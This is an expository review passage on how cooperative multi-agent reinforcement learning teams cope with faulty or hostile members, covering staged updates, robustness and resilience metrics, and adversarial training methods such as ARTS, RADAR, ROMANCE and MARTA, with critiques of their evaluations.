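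Replacing the whole team at once avoids mixing old and new members. Zhao and Li proved that switching policies together is safe if the predictions about each joint policy are accurate. But Ajmani and Shrira, in *Scheduling and Simulation*, note that operators of large computer systems can't upgrade every machine at once, because some are down at any time and halting the service is unacceptable. Dumitraș's system, Imago, avoids this problem by installing the new version on a separate set of machines and then switching over in a single step.

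This needs a second set of machines, which is much easier to arrange for software than for a fleet of robots. Also, if the new version has a flaw that the tests missed, every member has it from the start.

### Staged updates

The usual alternative is a *rolling upgrade*, in which the machines take turns to upgrade instead of all stopping together (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*). If the new version is bad, the operator can stop after the first few machines. But until the rollout is complete, machines running the old and new versions have to work together, and often nobody has tested that mixture.

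Suppose ten robots meet in random pairs while the operator updates them one at a time.

| Robots updated | Meetings between old and new | Meetings between two new robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 2% |
| 5 | 56% | 22% |
| 9 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

If the update makes robots keep right instead of left, problems peak when half the fleet has been updated and disappear once every robot has been. An operator who judges the update by the first robot will reject a version that would have worked well for the whole fleet. An operator who pauses at five robots, the halfway point, to be cautious will leave the fleet running when the problems are at their worst.

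The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In the earlier junction example, updating one robot raised the reward, but two updated robots collided. During a rollout, such a collision cannot happen with one updated robot and is rare with two. A trial on a single robot can therefore mislead in either direction.

One remedy is to separate installing an update from activating it. All ten robots could receive the new software over a week but continue to keep left until the last one has it, then switch together. The switch needs a reliable signal, because a robot that misses it will keep left after the others have changed. The Kafka proposal applies the same idea to message formats.

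Another remedy is to limit how many mixtures of versions can occur. If ten robots do different jobs and each may run either of two versions, there are 1,024 possible teams. With three versions, there are 59,049. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, supports at most two versions running together, and only during an upgrade. Elastic's *Troubleshoot upgrades* also advises operators to upgrade last the machines that can be elected to coordinate the others, to reduce the risk that the whole cluster switches version too early. If an operator always upgrades the ten robots in the same order, only 11 of the 1,024 teams can occur, including the all-old and all-new ones, and the operator could test them all in advance.

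### Learning without finding the culprit

A team may be able to protect itself without identifying the faulty agents. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, a central planner chooses an action for every agent at each step. A fixed but unknown group of agents sees the plan and may secretly replace its own actions. The planner sees the resulting states and rewards, but not who deviated or what they did.

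The planner tries to find the plan with the best guaranteed return, meaning the return it would earn if the hidden group did its worst. Its *security regret* is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best possible guarantee and the guarantee of the plan it used. Sun and Wang prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected security regret is at most

H²S√(AK) + D

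where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions, and K the number of episodes. D is the expected *response gap*, the difference between what the team actually earned and what it would have earned with the same plans under the worst attack. Averaged over the episodes, the first term halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

The response gap arises because the planner can't learn from attacks that don't happen. For example, robot 1 can take the left or the right aisle, and a hostile robot 2 can block one of them. If robot 2 never does so, the planner can't tell which aisle to avoid. Sun and Wang use a pair of cases like this to prove that no learning method can avoid the problem. The gap is zero if the hidden group does its worst in every episode.

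The best response also depends on whether the attacker can see the team's plan. Suppose robot 2 could block either aisle. If it sees the plan first, it can always block the aisle robot 1 is about to take. If it must choose without seeing the plan, robot 1 can pick an aisle at random and get through half the time. Sun and Wang show more generally that a team may need to randomise against an attacker that can't see its plans, but never against one that can.

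The guarantee is still very weak in practice. For two robots with three actions each, ten states and ten steps per episode, its upper limit on regret, including constants, falls below the largest possible regret only after about 200 billion episodes. Actual learning could be far quicker, since regret may be well below that limit. But the method also requires the planner to solve a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly before each episode, and Sun and Wang don't offer a fast way to do that.

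Their analysis can include an agent that turns hostile halfway through, by counting it as a member of the hidden group that had been holding back until then. All the episodes in which it behaved well can therefore add to the response gap. When a reliable teammate suddenly changes, the planner may have learned almost nothing about the damage that teammate can do.

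## Robustness, resilience and graceful degradation

An operator who wants to compare two teams, or two ways of handling a faulty member, has to measure how well a team copes. Researchers use several terms for this that are easy to confuse:

- *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing while a disturbance lasts.
- *Fault tolerance* is the ability to keep delivering the full service despite a stated number of faults of a stated kind.
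- *Graceful degradation* means that performance falls little by little as faults become more serious or more numerous.
- *Resilience* is the ability to withstand a disturbance without total failure and, in the stricter sense, to recover from it.

Ten robots whose task needs any nine of them can tolerate one crash fault, but they don't degrade gracefully because a second crash ends the task. If ten delivery robots work independently, each crash reduces the output by a tenth, so the team degrades gracefully but tolerates no faults.

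Authors disagree most about resilience. Phan defines it as withstanding disturbances and expects a resilient system to degrade gracefully "without failing entirely", but doesn't require it to recover. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) say in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* that a resilient group must "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. In their later comparison of people and language models, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues describe robustness as resisting change without reorganising.

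Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by when the disturbance ends. For a joint policy π and disturbances u drawn from some set,

robustness = average return of π from a normal start, while u lasts

resilience = average return of π from the state that u left behind, once u is over

Suppose a robot malfunctions and causes a pile-up in the aisle. Robustness is the team's performance during the malfunction, and resilience is its performance after a mechanic has fixed the robot but left the pile-up in place. If nobody fixes the robot, the team has no resilience score, so this definition doesn't cover recovery from a lasting partial change.

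### One fall and recovery

Suppose team A earns 100 points per step until one of its members changes its policy. The team's score immediately drops to 40 points per step, climbs steadily to 80 over the next ten steps as the other members adapt, and stays there.

The *depth of the fall* is 60 points. The *time to recovery* is ten steps if recovery means reaching 80, but the team never recovers if it means reaching 100. The *accumulated loss* is the area between the old level and the new curve. During the climb, the shortfall shrinks from 60 to 20 and averages 40, so the team loses 400 points over the ten steps and 20 more in every later step.

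Team B also starts at 100. It falls only to 70 but stays there.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the fall | 60 | 30 |
| Time to get back to 80 | 10 steps | never |
| Loss after 10 steps | 400 | 300 |
| Loss after 20 steps | 600 | 600 |
| Loss after 50 steps | 1,200 | 1,500 |

Team B's performance drops less, but team A recovers faster. Which team loses less overall depends on whether the operator can replace the changed member within 20 steps. Which team recovers faster also depends on the standard for recovery. If that standard is 70, team A takes 7.5 steps to recover, while team B never drops below it.

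Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine the fall and the recovery into one score. They compare a disturbed run with a reference run that had no disturbance, and calculate

J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δtᵣ) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δtᵣ)

where tᵢ is the time at which the disturbance starts, Δt_f the time from then to the lowest point, and Δtᵣ the time from there to the end of the recovery period. F and G are performance as a share of the reference in those two phases. Team A hits its lowest point at once and then averages 60% of the reference for ten steps. If we count time from the start of the run, it scores 0.80 when its member changes at step 10 and 0.96 when the same thing happens at step 90. Scores are therefore comparable only if the disturbances come at the same time.

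When there are two disturbances, the researchers reward improvement by multiplying the average of the two scores by 1 + (second score − first score) and capping the result at 1. A team that scores 0.5 and then 0.9 therefore gets 0.98, more than the 0.9 given to a team that scores 0.9 both times. In one of their tests, trained agents scored higher after three mild disturbances than after two, which the researchers attribute to this reward for improvement. But the formula could produce such a result even if the agents had learned nothing between disturbances.

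### A study with 82,620 tests

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison of robustness and resilience, using teams that share a reward. All 18 tasks are simulations based on real robots or real data.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands push, stack, turn or throw objects |
| Drones | 6 | Small quadrotors fly to targets, sometimes among obstacles |
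| Traffic | 3 | Signals control a 5-by-5 grid of junctions, or cars in a line adjust their speed |
| Power grid | 3 | Between 6 and 38 solar inverters keep the voltage within limits |

The researchers trained teams with three common algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO) and varied 15 training choices one at a time. They then tested each team without disturbance and under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected what agents observed, six affected how they acted, and one changed the environment, for example by adding obstacles. The disturbances to observations and actions were random, chosen to do the most harm at that moment, or learned so as to do the most harm over the whole run. Each had a mild version for all agents and a stronger version for a single agent.

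Under "mild" action disturbances, a disturbed policy replaced each agent's own policy 10% of the time. For the single agent, the rate was 20%, although according to the appendix, the learned hostile policy controlled its agent all the time.

The researchers ran 27 tests on each team, 13 of robustness, 13 of resilience and one without disturbance. They trained a team for each combination of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 versions of the training setup, which makes 3,060 teams and 82,620 tests.

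The six disturbances to a single agent's actions and observations resemble the effects of a partial policy change. The other agents' policies stayed fixed, so the study measures how well existing policies handle the disturbances, not whether teammates can learn to work around a changed member.

Two drone examples show that a team can be resilient without being robust, and vice versa. In the first, noisy observations kept two drones from holding their exact positions, so they were not robust, but they were resilient because they flew to their targets normally once the noise stopped. In the second, the drones were robust to extra obstacles but not resilient, because they did badly when they started from the state the disturbance had left them in. They were so close to the target that one accelerated too fast and overshot it, and both then had trouble settling. The appendix headings for these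 two examples are swapped.

### Does good teamwork predict robustness?

Teams that performed well without a disturbance also tended to perform well during and after mild ones. This link weakened as disturbances did more harm. This pattern was strong across the disturbances, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. For disturbances to actions alone, it was weak (0.37 for robustness) and became significant only when Li and colleagues left out MADDPG.

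Some of the link between normal earnings and robustness under mild disturbances follows from the definition of robustness as what a team earns while disturbed. If a disturbance hardly changes those earnings, a team that normally earns a lot also gets a high robustness score. By this definition, a team that drops from 100 to 60 is more robust than one that drops from 50 to 45, although the first loses 40% and the second only 10%. The operator probably does want the team that earns 60, but its higher score doesn't mean it is hard to disturb.

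Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to another. Correlations were significantly lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind. Teams that coped with a mild disturbance to every agent also didn't necessarily cope with a strong disturbance to one agent. This second result is more relevant to partial change, but the evidence for it is weaker. The statistical test used 144 correlations, although 12 disturbances form only 66 different pairs, so the researchers apparently counted pairs more than once. Li and colleagues also call these disturbances "uncorrelated", but the test shows only that some correlations are lower than others.

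An earlier apple-gathering experiment by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had a similar result. Agents trained by reinforcement learning generally coped better than GPT-4-based agents when apples suddenly vanished, but the GPT-4-based agents did better when two greedy bots joined temporarily. After the bots left, the reinforcement-learning agents kept depleting the apples at the same rate, whereas the GPT-4-based agents seemed to adjust. Choosing agents based only on how they handled vanishing apples would therefore have favored the group that coped worse with greedy newcomers.

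The choice of algorithm made no significant difference overall in Li and colleagues' study. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, probably because it adds random noise to actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations.

### Which training choices matter

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training choice had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. One of the most reliable choices was to make the critic, which estimates future reward, learn faster than the policy it helps train.

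Another method was to save the best version of a team during training instead of the last one. This raised robustness by about 14% on average, performance without disturbance by about 3%, and resilience by about 2%. The researchers chose the best version by its combined score on these same three measures, so some improvement was guaranteed. The method is still useful because robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, which an engineer who watches only ordinary performance would miss.

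*Parameter sharing*, in which all agents use the same network, usually reduced robustness. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy depends on every agent following it, so it works badly when one doesn't. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are very similar.

Some of the advice depends on what else the engineer changes. Turning off GAE, a common way of estimating how good an action was, improved results when it was the only change. So did switching to Leaky ReLU, which lets a network unit pass on a weak signal where the usual version would pass on none. But in an analysis of the best combinations of settings, both changes were associated with slightly worse team results. GAE also helped greatly in a different set of robot simulations. It would be unwise to adopt either change without testing it on the task at hand.

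With the best settings for each task, performance without disturbance rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains may be overstated because the researchers used the same scores to choose the settings. However, the settings also raised the three measures by 89%, 66% and 83% for a training method designed for robustness, which the researchers had not used when choosing the settings.

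### Recovering into mutual defection

A team with a shared reward can recover only by earning more of it. Agents with separate rewards can also settle at a low joint reward. When two pallet robots play grim trigger and A's gripper jams once, their joint reward drops from 6 to 5 for two rounds and then stays at 2. If we measured only how soon the reward steadies, we would wrongly conclude that the robots recovered in two rounds.

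They would look even better in the next test. If A now cooperates by mistake, the joint reward rises from 2 to 5 for that round, so the pair seems to benefit from disturbances. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* that a group of agents that do nothing can appear highly resilient. Such a group has little reward to lose. The measure therefore has to include joint welfare and use what the robots would have earned without the first fault as its baseline.

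Joint welfare isn't enough either, because it can stay high while the cooperators lose. If B keeps cooperating while A always defects, the pair still earns 5 points out of a possible 6, but A gets all of them. In the lake example, when four boats cut their catch to save the fish from a fifth that overfishes, the total catch stays at 98% of its old level over 12 rounds, but each of the four gets only 73% of what it had before.

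Measuring only equality would be worse, because mutual defection is perfectly equal. For the pallet robots, the last column of the table gives the harmonic mean of equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) and the share of joint reward kept. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use the harmonic mean to combine their indicators because a single low value pulls it down sharply.

| Where the robots end up | Reward per round (A, B) | Joint reward kept | Equality | Combined |
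|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate again | 3, 3 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| They take turns defecting | 2.5, 2.5 on average | 83% | 1 | 0.91 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 83% | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 33% | 1 | 0.50 |

Mutual defection now comes last, as it probably should, but the order of the last two rows depends on how the Gini coefficient is scaled. With two agents, the coefficient can't exceed 0.5, and some researchers rescale it to run up to 1. Equality and the combined score in the third row would then both be 0, putting that row last. Whether it is worse for both robots to earn 1 or for one to earn 5 and the other nothing is a value judgement, and researchers should make it knowingly when they choose the formula.

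When agents share a resource, a measure should also include how much of that resource is left. When one boat on the fully used lake starts overfishing, the total catch rises from 50 to 60 tonnes for two rounds before the fish begin to run out. In a short test that counted only the catch, the defection would look like an improvement.

Even a resilience measure with several indicators can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) scored the resilience of two randomly moving agents around an apple tree in 500 runs, using apples eaten, apples left, equality, and the wait between apples. They then inferred rewards that would favour the higher-scoring runs and used those rewards to train new agents. Some of these agents scored high on resilience by being so cautious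 that they ate very little, so the researchers also looked at total reward, how often agents took the last apple, and how much results varied between runs.

The selected version combined the inferred reward with a reward for each agent's own apples. It was tested under three disturbances in which apples vanished, regrowth slowed, or one agent moved at random for 150 steps, a brief, partial change. The agents took the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. Their resilience score was not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, but they ate more than the QMIX agents and kept the tree alive longer, so the resilience score alone does not reflect much of the benefit. The results combine all three disturbances, so they don't show how well the agents coped when one of them moved at random.

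### Collaboration as a source of resilience

Shraga and colleagues asked whether groups that communicate adapt better when their environment changes. They call a group resilient if it keeps at least a certain fraction of its performance in any environment that differs from the original by no more than a set amount. They trained groups in three games, changed the environment (for instance, by adding walls or removing apples), and let the agents continue learning.

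The agents communicated in several ways. In one, each agent sent the others the experiences in which the reward differed most from the agent's prediction, and the others learned from them too. In another, agents sent simple symbols and learned to choose ones that would have reduced the whole group's prediction error.

The table shows the average fraction of performance that groups kept after the largest changes.

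| Game | No communication | Four ways of communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (seven agents harvest apples and clean a river) | 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Harvest (agents share apples that regrow) | 0.25 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| Multi-Taxi (taxis carry passengers) | 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.38 |

Across all sizes of change, communicating groups kept a larger fraction of their performance in 35 of 36 comparisons and the same fraction in the other. Many of these groups had also performed better before the change, so a low starting score doesn't explain their smaller relative losses. In a fourth game, five miners could dig iron alone or gold in pairs, and sharing surprising experiences again helped when new walls appeared. But even the best groups lost more than 60% of their performance after the largest changes in the table, and each average comes from only eight runs.

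Adapting to a changed environment is a different ability from coping with a teammate whose policy has changed. A new obstacle is in the same place for every agent, and every agent reports it honestly. If one robot finds a fallen crate in the aisle and tells the rest, they can all avoid it. But if the changed robot reports a crate that isn't there, the whole fleet takes a needless detour.

Sharing the most surprising experiences could make this worse. A robot with a faulty sensor gets many rewards it didn't predict, so its misleading experiences would be among the first it sends to the others. The agents in these experiments also kept learning after the change, whereas many deployed teams have fixed policies. To find out whether collaboration helps against partial change, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the environment unchanged and one of the communicating agents faulty.

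## Training and testing teams with adversarial substitutes

The most direct way to find out how a team copes with a faulty member is to deliberately add one. Developers can do this during training, so that the other agents get used to unreliable partners, or afterward, as a test. One way to produce faulty agents is to train an *antagonist*, an agent whose reward rises when the team's reward falls. Its ordinary teammates are called *protagonists*.

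*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called ARTS (Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme). Researchers at LMU Munich developed it with engineers from Siemens and tested it in a simulated factory.

### How ARTS works

The *antagonist-ratio* is the share of a team's positions that antagonists take over. In ARTS, the developer chooses this ratio before training and keeps it fixed. At a ratio of 0.25, every practice game of a four-agent team includes exactly one antagonist. Training then goes like this:

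1. Each position in the team gets two policies, one for a protagonist and one for an antagonist, so a team of four needs eight policies.
2. Before each episode, the program picks positions at random for the antagonists. Protagonists fill the rest.
3. The mixed team plays the episode.
4. The program uses the results to improve a single value function, Q, which estimates the protagonists' return from the current state and the actions of all the agents.
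5. The protagonists that played shift towards actions that raise Q, and the antagonists that played shift towards actions that lower it.

One value function is enough for both sides because the antagonists' reward is the protagonists' reward with the sign reversed. If a situation is worth 12 points to the protagonists, it is worth −12 to the antagonists. After the episode, the program goes back over its steps and moves the estimate for each one towards

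r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the protagonists' reward at that step, s′ is the next state, and a′ is what the mixed team does there.

The random draw saves a lot of training. In a team of eight with four antagonists, each protagonist could face 35 combinations of hostile teammates. ARTS trains 16 policies in total, rather than a separate hostile team for each combination, and relies on neural networks to generalise from the mixtures it draws.

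Only the antagonists can tell who is on which side, so the protagonists have to learn a policy that works reasonably well whoever their teammates are.

### The simulated factory

The factory is a 5-by-5 grid of machines connected by conveyor belts. Four or eight agents enter on the left. Each has four random tasks, split into two groups, and works through one group at a time. Each task needs a particular type of machine, and a machine serves one agent per time step. Agents leave by the exit on the right when they have finished their tasks. The belts run in both directions, but agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so an agent that stands in the wrong place can hold up the others.

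The team earns 1 point for each task and 1 for each agent that finishes and gets out, and loses 0.1 points per step for each agent still working. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. Phan and colleagues trained teams at ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, using either QMIX or independent learning. They did 50 training runs for each setting, each lasting 5,000 episodes.

They then stopped the learning and paired protagonists with antagonists from randomly drawn runs, with 50 pairings per combination and 100 episodes per pairing. They measured the *completion rate*, the share of protagonists that finished their tasks and reached the exit.

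The test closest to a single partial change has four agents, including one antagonist. In this test, teams trained with QMIX completed more than half of their protagonists' work lists, regardless of the antagonist-ratio in training. Undisturbed QMIX teams reached a completion rate close to 100% by the end of training, so one hostile agent reduced the other three agents' completions by less than half.

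This result is reassuring about the factory, but it isn't evidence for ARTS, because teams trained without antagonists passed the same mark. The benefit of ARTS was clearer in harsher tests. When antagonists held at least three quarters of the positions, teams trained without them never got above 50%, whereas those trained at a ratio of 0.75 coped well. Four-agent teams of independent learners also did better against antagonists if they had met more of them in training.

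### Caution has a price

Agents trained at a ratio of 0.75 did worse than usual when their teammates were sound agents from purely cooperative training. Phan and colleagues describe the agents trained at this ratio as somewhat conservative. The antagonists try to block other agents' paths, and since the protagonists can't tell which agents are antagonists, they learn to avoid all of them.

For example, suppose robot A in the aisle can either keep left or wait until its partner has passed. A partner that is working properly keeps left, while a hostile one deliberately causes a collision. The rewards in this example are invented.

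| | A keeps left | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound partner** | 10 | 2 |
| **Hostile partner** | −10 | 2 |

If a share p of A's partners are hostile, keeping left earns an average of 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p points. This is more than the 2 points from waiting only if p is below 0.4. A robot trained with hostile partners a quarter of the time therefore learns to keep left, and one trained with them half the time learns to wait. If only one partner in 100 is hostile in actual use, the first robot averages 9.8 points and the second 2.

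The ratio works like an assumption about how often partners fail. If a developer sets it far too high, the team will be safe but slow.

Caution may be only part of the explanation. In the eight-agent factory, independent learners trained at a ratio of 0.75 had a completion rate above 60% when at least half of the team was hostile, but did rather poorly when less than half was. They had always trained with only two protagonists, so they may never have learned to share the machines, as six protagonists must when only two agents are hostile. Researchers could check this by training two protagonists alongside six agents that stay out of the way. If those protagonists also did badly when tested with more protagonists, hostility wouldn't be the reason.

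### Do antagonists find more flaws than random agents?

ARTS also produces a *test suite*, a set of ready-made antagonists that a developer can put into any other team that does the same job, without knowing how that team works inside. Phan and colleagues score a suite by its *flaw probability*, which is 1 minus the completion rate of the teams it is tried on.

Some of the best antagonists came from QMixMax, an extreme version of ARTS in which one protagonist faces a team made up entirely of antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, the seven antagonists have six actions each, which gives 279,936 joint actions. Checking them all to find the worst for the protagonist would take too long. QMIX avoids this search because its estimate of the joint value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. Each antagonist can therefore pick its own best action separately, which requires only 42 comparisons.

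QMixMax produced poor protagonists, whose performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 episodes. But its antagonists had the highest flaw probability in the four-agent factory, at 67%. In the eight-agent factory, antagonists trained by independent learning at a ratio of 0.75 had the highest, at 71%. Agents that acted at random had the lowest flaw probability in both factories, and Phan and colleagues conclude that trained antagonists detect flaws more reliably.

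The comparison doesn't support this conclusion well. The random agents replaced half of each team, while the trained antagonists replaced at least three quarters, so some or all of the difference could come from the number of agents replaced rather than the antagonists' skill. The flaw probability also counts every protagonist that didn't finish, whatever the cause. The averages include eight-agent teams of independent learners that had failed to complete anything in training even without an antagonist. A fair test would replace the same number of agents in both cases and subtract the failures that happen without any replacement.

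### A new ratio in every phase

A year later, Phan and colleagues introduced RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios), so that developers would no longer have to choose an antagonist ratio. RADAR draws a new ratio between 0 and 1 at the start of each ten-episode phase. Protagonists and antagonists learn in alternate phases. Training lasted 4,000 phases, or 40,000 episodes, eight times as many as with ARTS.

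The number of antagonists is the ratio times the team size, rounded up. Taken literally, this rule makes one, two, three and four antagonists equally likely in a team of four. A quarter of the phases would then have no protagonists, and the complete team would almost never practise together. In a team of 16, only one phase in 16 would have a single antagonist, although that case matters most for partial change.

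Because the number of protagonists now varies, a value function with a fixed number of inputs no longer works. RADAR has two value functions, one for each side, and each is simply the sum of its members' individual estimates. A sum can have any number of terms. The protagonists' sum is trained towards

(number of protagonists / N) × protagonists' return

where N is the team size, and the antagonists' sum towards the negative of this.

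The fraction seems to give games with few antagonists even more weight, although Phan and colleagues say it keeps them from counting too much. Suppose each protagonist earns 5 points, so that four protagonists earn 20 and one earns 5. The fraction changes these returns to 20 and 1.25, so the first counts 16 times as much as the second instead of four times. Dividing by the number of protagonists would have made them equal. RADAR may still work well with this formula, but a developer who reuses it should check the scaling.

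### Tests with unfamiliar teammates

For RADAR, Phan and colleagues also prepared a broader set of 40 test cases before training began. In ten of them, sound agents from other training runs filled half of the positions. The other 30 contained antagonists, with ten cases each for antagonist ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After every ten training episodes, they ran 50 test episodes of each case, or 2,000 in total.

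They report two scores. *Cooperation performance* is the average result with the unfamiliar sound agents. *Worst-case performance* is the worst result among the 40 cases. Both scores count only what the original protagonists achieve, relative to their number.

The tests used the factory and a hunting game. In the hunting game, four predators chase two prey on a 7-by-7 grid, or eight chase four on a 10-by-10 grid. A predator can catch prey only if another predator is within sight, so an antagonist can harm the team just by staying away. The table compares RADAR with three methods that train without antagonists: independent learning, a version of QMIX, and COMA, which estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's result.

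| Task | Agents | Cooperation performance | Worst-case performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, small grid | 4 | RADAR slightly behind | About equal |
| Hunting, large grid | 8 | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR best |
| Factory | 4 | RADAR slightly behind | RADAR best |
| Factory | 16 | RADAR best | RADAR best |

A fifth method, M3DDPG, trains each agent as if all its teammates were hostile. It came last in every test, so this assumption gave neither good cooperation nor protection.

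Training with antagonists slightly reduced RADAR's cooperation in three of the four tasks, but not in the most crowded one. Perhaps the phases with only a few protagonists gave the agents an easier start there.

The results also show why a fixed ratio is hard to choose. In the four-agent factory, a version of RADAR trained without antagonists did better on average than one trained at a ratio of 0.5, but in the 16-agent factory it did worse. The version with a single protagonist learned fastest at first, then got worse as the antagonists learned to stall it.

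That decline casts doubt on the earlier ARTS results. A lone protagonist in the four-agent ARTS factory ended training with a completion rate close to 100%, despite three antagonists. The two simulations differ in some details, but in the later one a single agent can keep the others out by parking on the entry path. The ARTS antagonists had far less training and probably did far less harm than a hostile agent could.

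RADAR's own tests favored it. All the test antagonists came from versions of RADAR with fixed ratios, so the RADAR teams had trained against much the same kind of opponent, while the competing teams hadn't. Antagonists from an unrelated method would have made the comparison fairer.

### Fewer faults, better chosen

In ARTS and RADAR, an antagonist stays hostile for the whole episode. Later methods limit how often an attacker can interfere and let it choose when. One is ROMANCE, which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues present in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. Its attacker can interfere only a fixed number of times per episode. Each time, it picks one agent and forces that agent to take the action its own policy rates lowest.

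A team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that one, so ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers. In each generation, it selects attackers, favouring the most harmful, and trains them further. A new attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random. The team then trains against the selected attackers.

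The researchers tested five kinds of training on six StarCraft maps. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over the six.

| The team trained with | No attacks | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks (plain QMIX) | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| One learning attacker | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Several learning attackers | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 96 | 83 | 83 |

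On average, ROMANCE training did not reduce a team's performance when there were no attacks. The researchers' example of a battle suggests that this is because the team learned to be cautious only when something was visibly wrong. When an attack drew one unit away from the group, the plain QMIX team kept advancing without it and took heavy damage. The ROMANCE team fell back, waited for the missing unit to rejoin, and then advanced.

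However, the evolved attackers in the test came from further runs of ROMANCE, so ROMANCE, like RADAR, had an advantage in its own test. On the map with three marines on each side, ROMANCE won 90% of its games against evolved attackers, compared with 21% for plain QMIX. Its training didn't help against random attacks on the same map, where ROMANCE won 78% and plain QMIX won 79%.

Results also depend on the number of attacks. On a map with five units, Yuan and colleagues trained for eight attacks per episode and then varied the number. ROMANCE won 82% of games with eight attacks, 67% with ten and 41.5% with 14, while plain QMIX won 27%, 12% and 2.8%. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a five-unit QMIX team won 1.0% of its games when one unit always took its lowest-rated action. So 14 well-timed bad actions can be nearly as harmful as a permanent change, at least for a team without special training.

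*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a penalty. Its method, MARTA, adds two learning programs to the team's training. At each step, the *Switcher* either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to malfunction. The *Adversary* then controls that agent's action, which can be random or as harmful as possible. The Switcher loses c points for each malfunction, so it gains from causing one only where the team would lose more than c.

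For example, suppose a malfunction lowers the team's score by 6 points at a junction and by 0.5 on an open road. With c = 2, the Switcher causes malfunctions only at the junction. If c is 0, it causes them everywhere, and the team becomes overcautious, as it can with a permanent antagonist. In a traffic simulation, the Switcher concentrated its malfunctions at intersections, entrances and exits.

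Mguni and colleagues report that MARTA improved final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft, 44.6% in a foraging game and 21.4% in a game of tag. These gains are relative, so a rise in the win rate from 3% to 6.5% would count as 116.7%, as would a rise from 30% to 65%. They also prove that the training settles on a stable solution if the value estimates come from a table or a linear formula. The proof doesn't cover the deep neural networks that such teams normally use.

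Penalising the Switcher for each malfunction can keep the team from training for changes that are mild but permanent. Suppose a slipped camera loses the team 0.1 points at every step, or 10 points over 100 steps. With c = 2, the Switcher would never imitate this fault, because each step would incur a 2-point penalty and do only 0.1 points of damage. The team would practise for the 6-point accident at the junction but never for the slipped camera, which does more harm in total.

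### Acting on an estimate of who is hostile

All of these methods train the team to cope with hostile agents without explicitly identifying them. The Bayesian-game method that Li, Guo and colleagues tested in StarCraft adds that step. It treats each teammate's hostility as a hidden *type*, game theorists' term for a fact about a player that the others don't know.

In the aisle, robot A could estimate each partner's type instead of trusting everyone or no one. Suppose half of its partners in training are hostile, and A can watch each partner pass another robot first. Sound robots keep left 95% of the time and hostile ones 50%. If A sees the partner keep left, the probability that it is hostile drops to 34%, which is below the threshold of 40%, so A keeps left too. If the partner goes right, the probability rises to 91%, and A waits.

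| A's policy | With a sound partner | With a hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Always waits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decides by its estimate | 9.6 | −4 | 2.8 |

With sound partners, the estimate lets A avoid almost all of the loss that caution would cause. But this gain depends on hostile robots behaving differently from sound ones while A is watching. If they always keep left while A is watching, a partner that A has seen keep left still has a 51% probability of being hostile. That is high enough that A goes back to waiting for nearly every partner.

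In the StarCraft test, the hostile units' teammates did about as well as agents that knew which units were hostile, so the teammates could evidently tell which units were hostile.

### An antagonist is not an update

Few updates make an agent try to ruin its team. A new version that keeps right instead of left causes collisions unintentionally, and it would work well with other agents that keep right. So it isn't obvious that we can learn anything about updates by testing a team with adversarial substitutes.

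There is a good reason to think it might. Suppose the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ stay fixed, and an antagonist π* really is the most harmful policy that agent i could have. Then

U(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≥ U(π*, π₋ᵢ) for every possible new policy πᵢ′

where U is the team's expected return. The antagonist's result would be a floor that no update of agent i could fall below, however strange.

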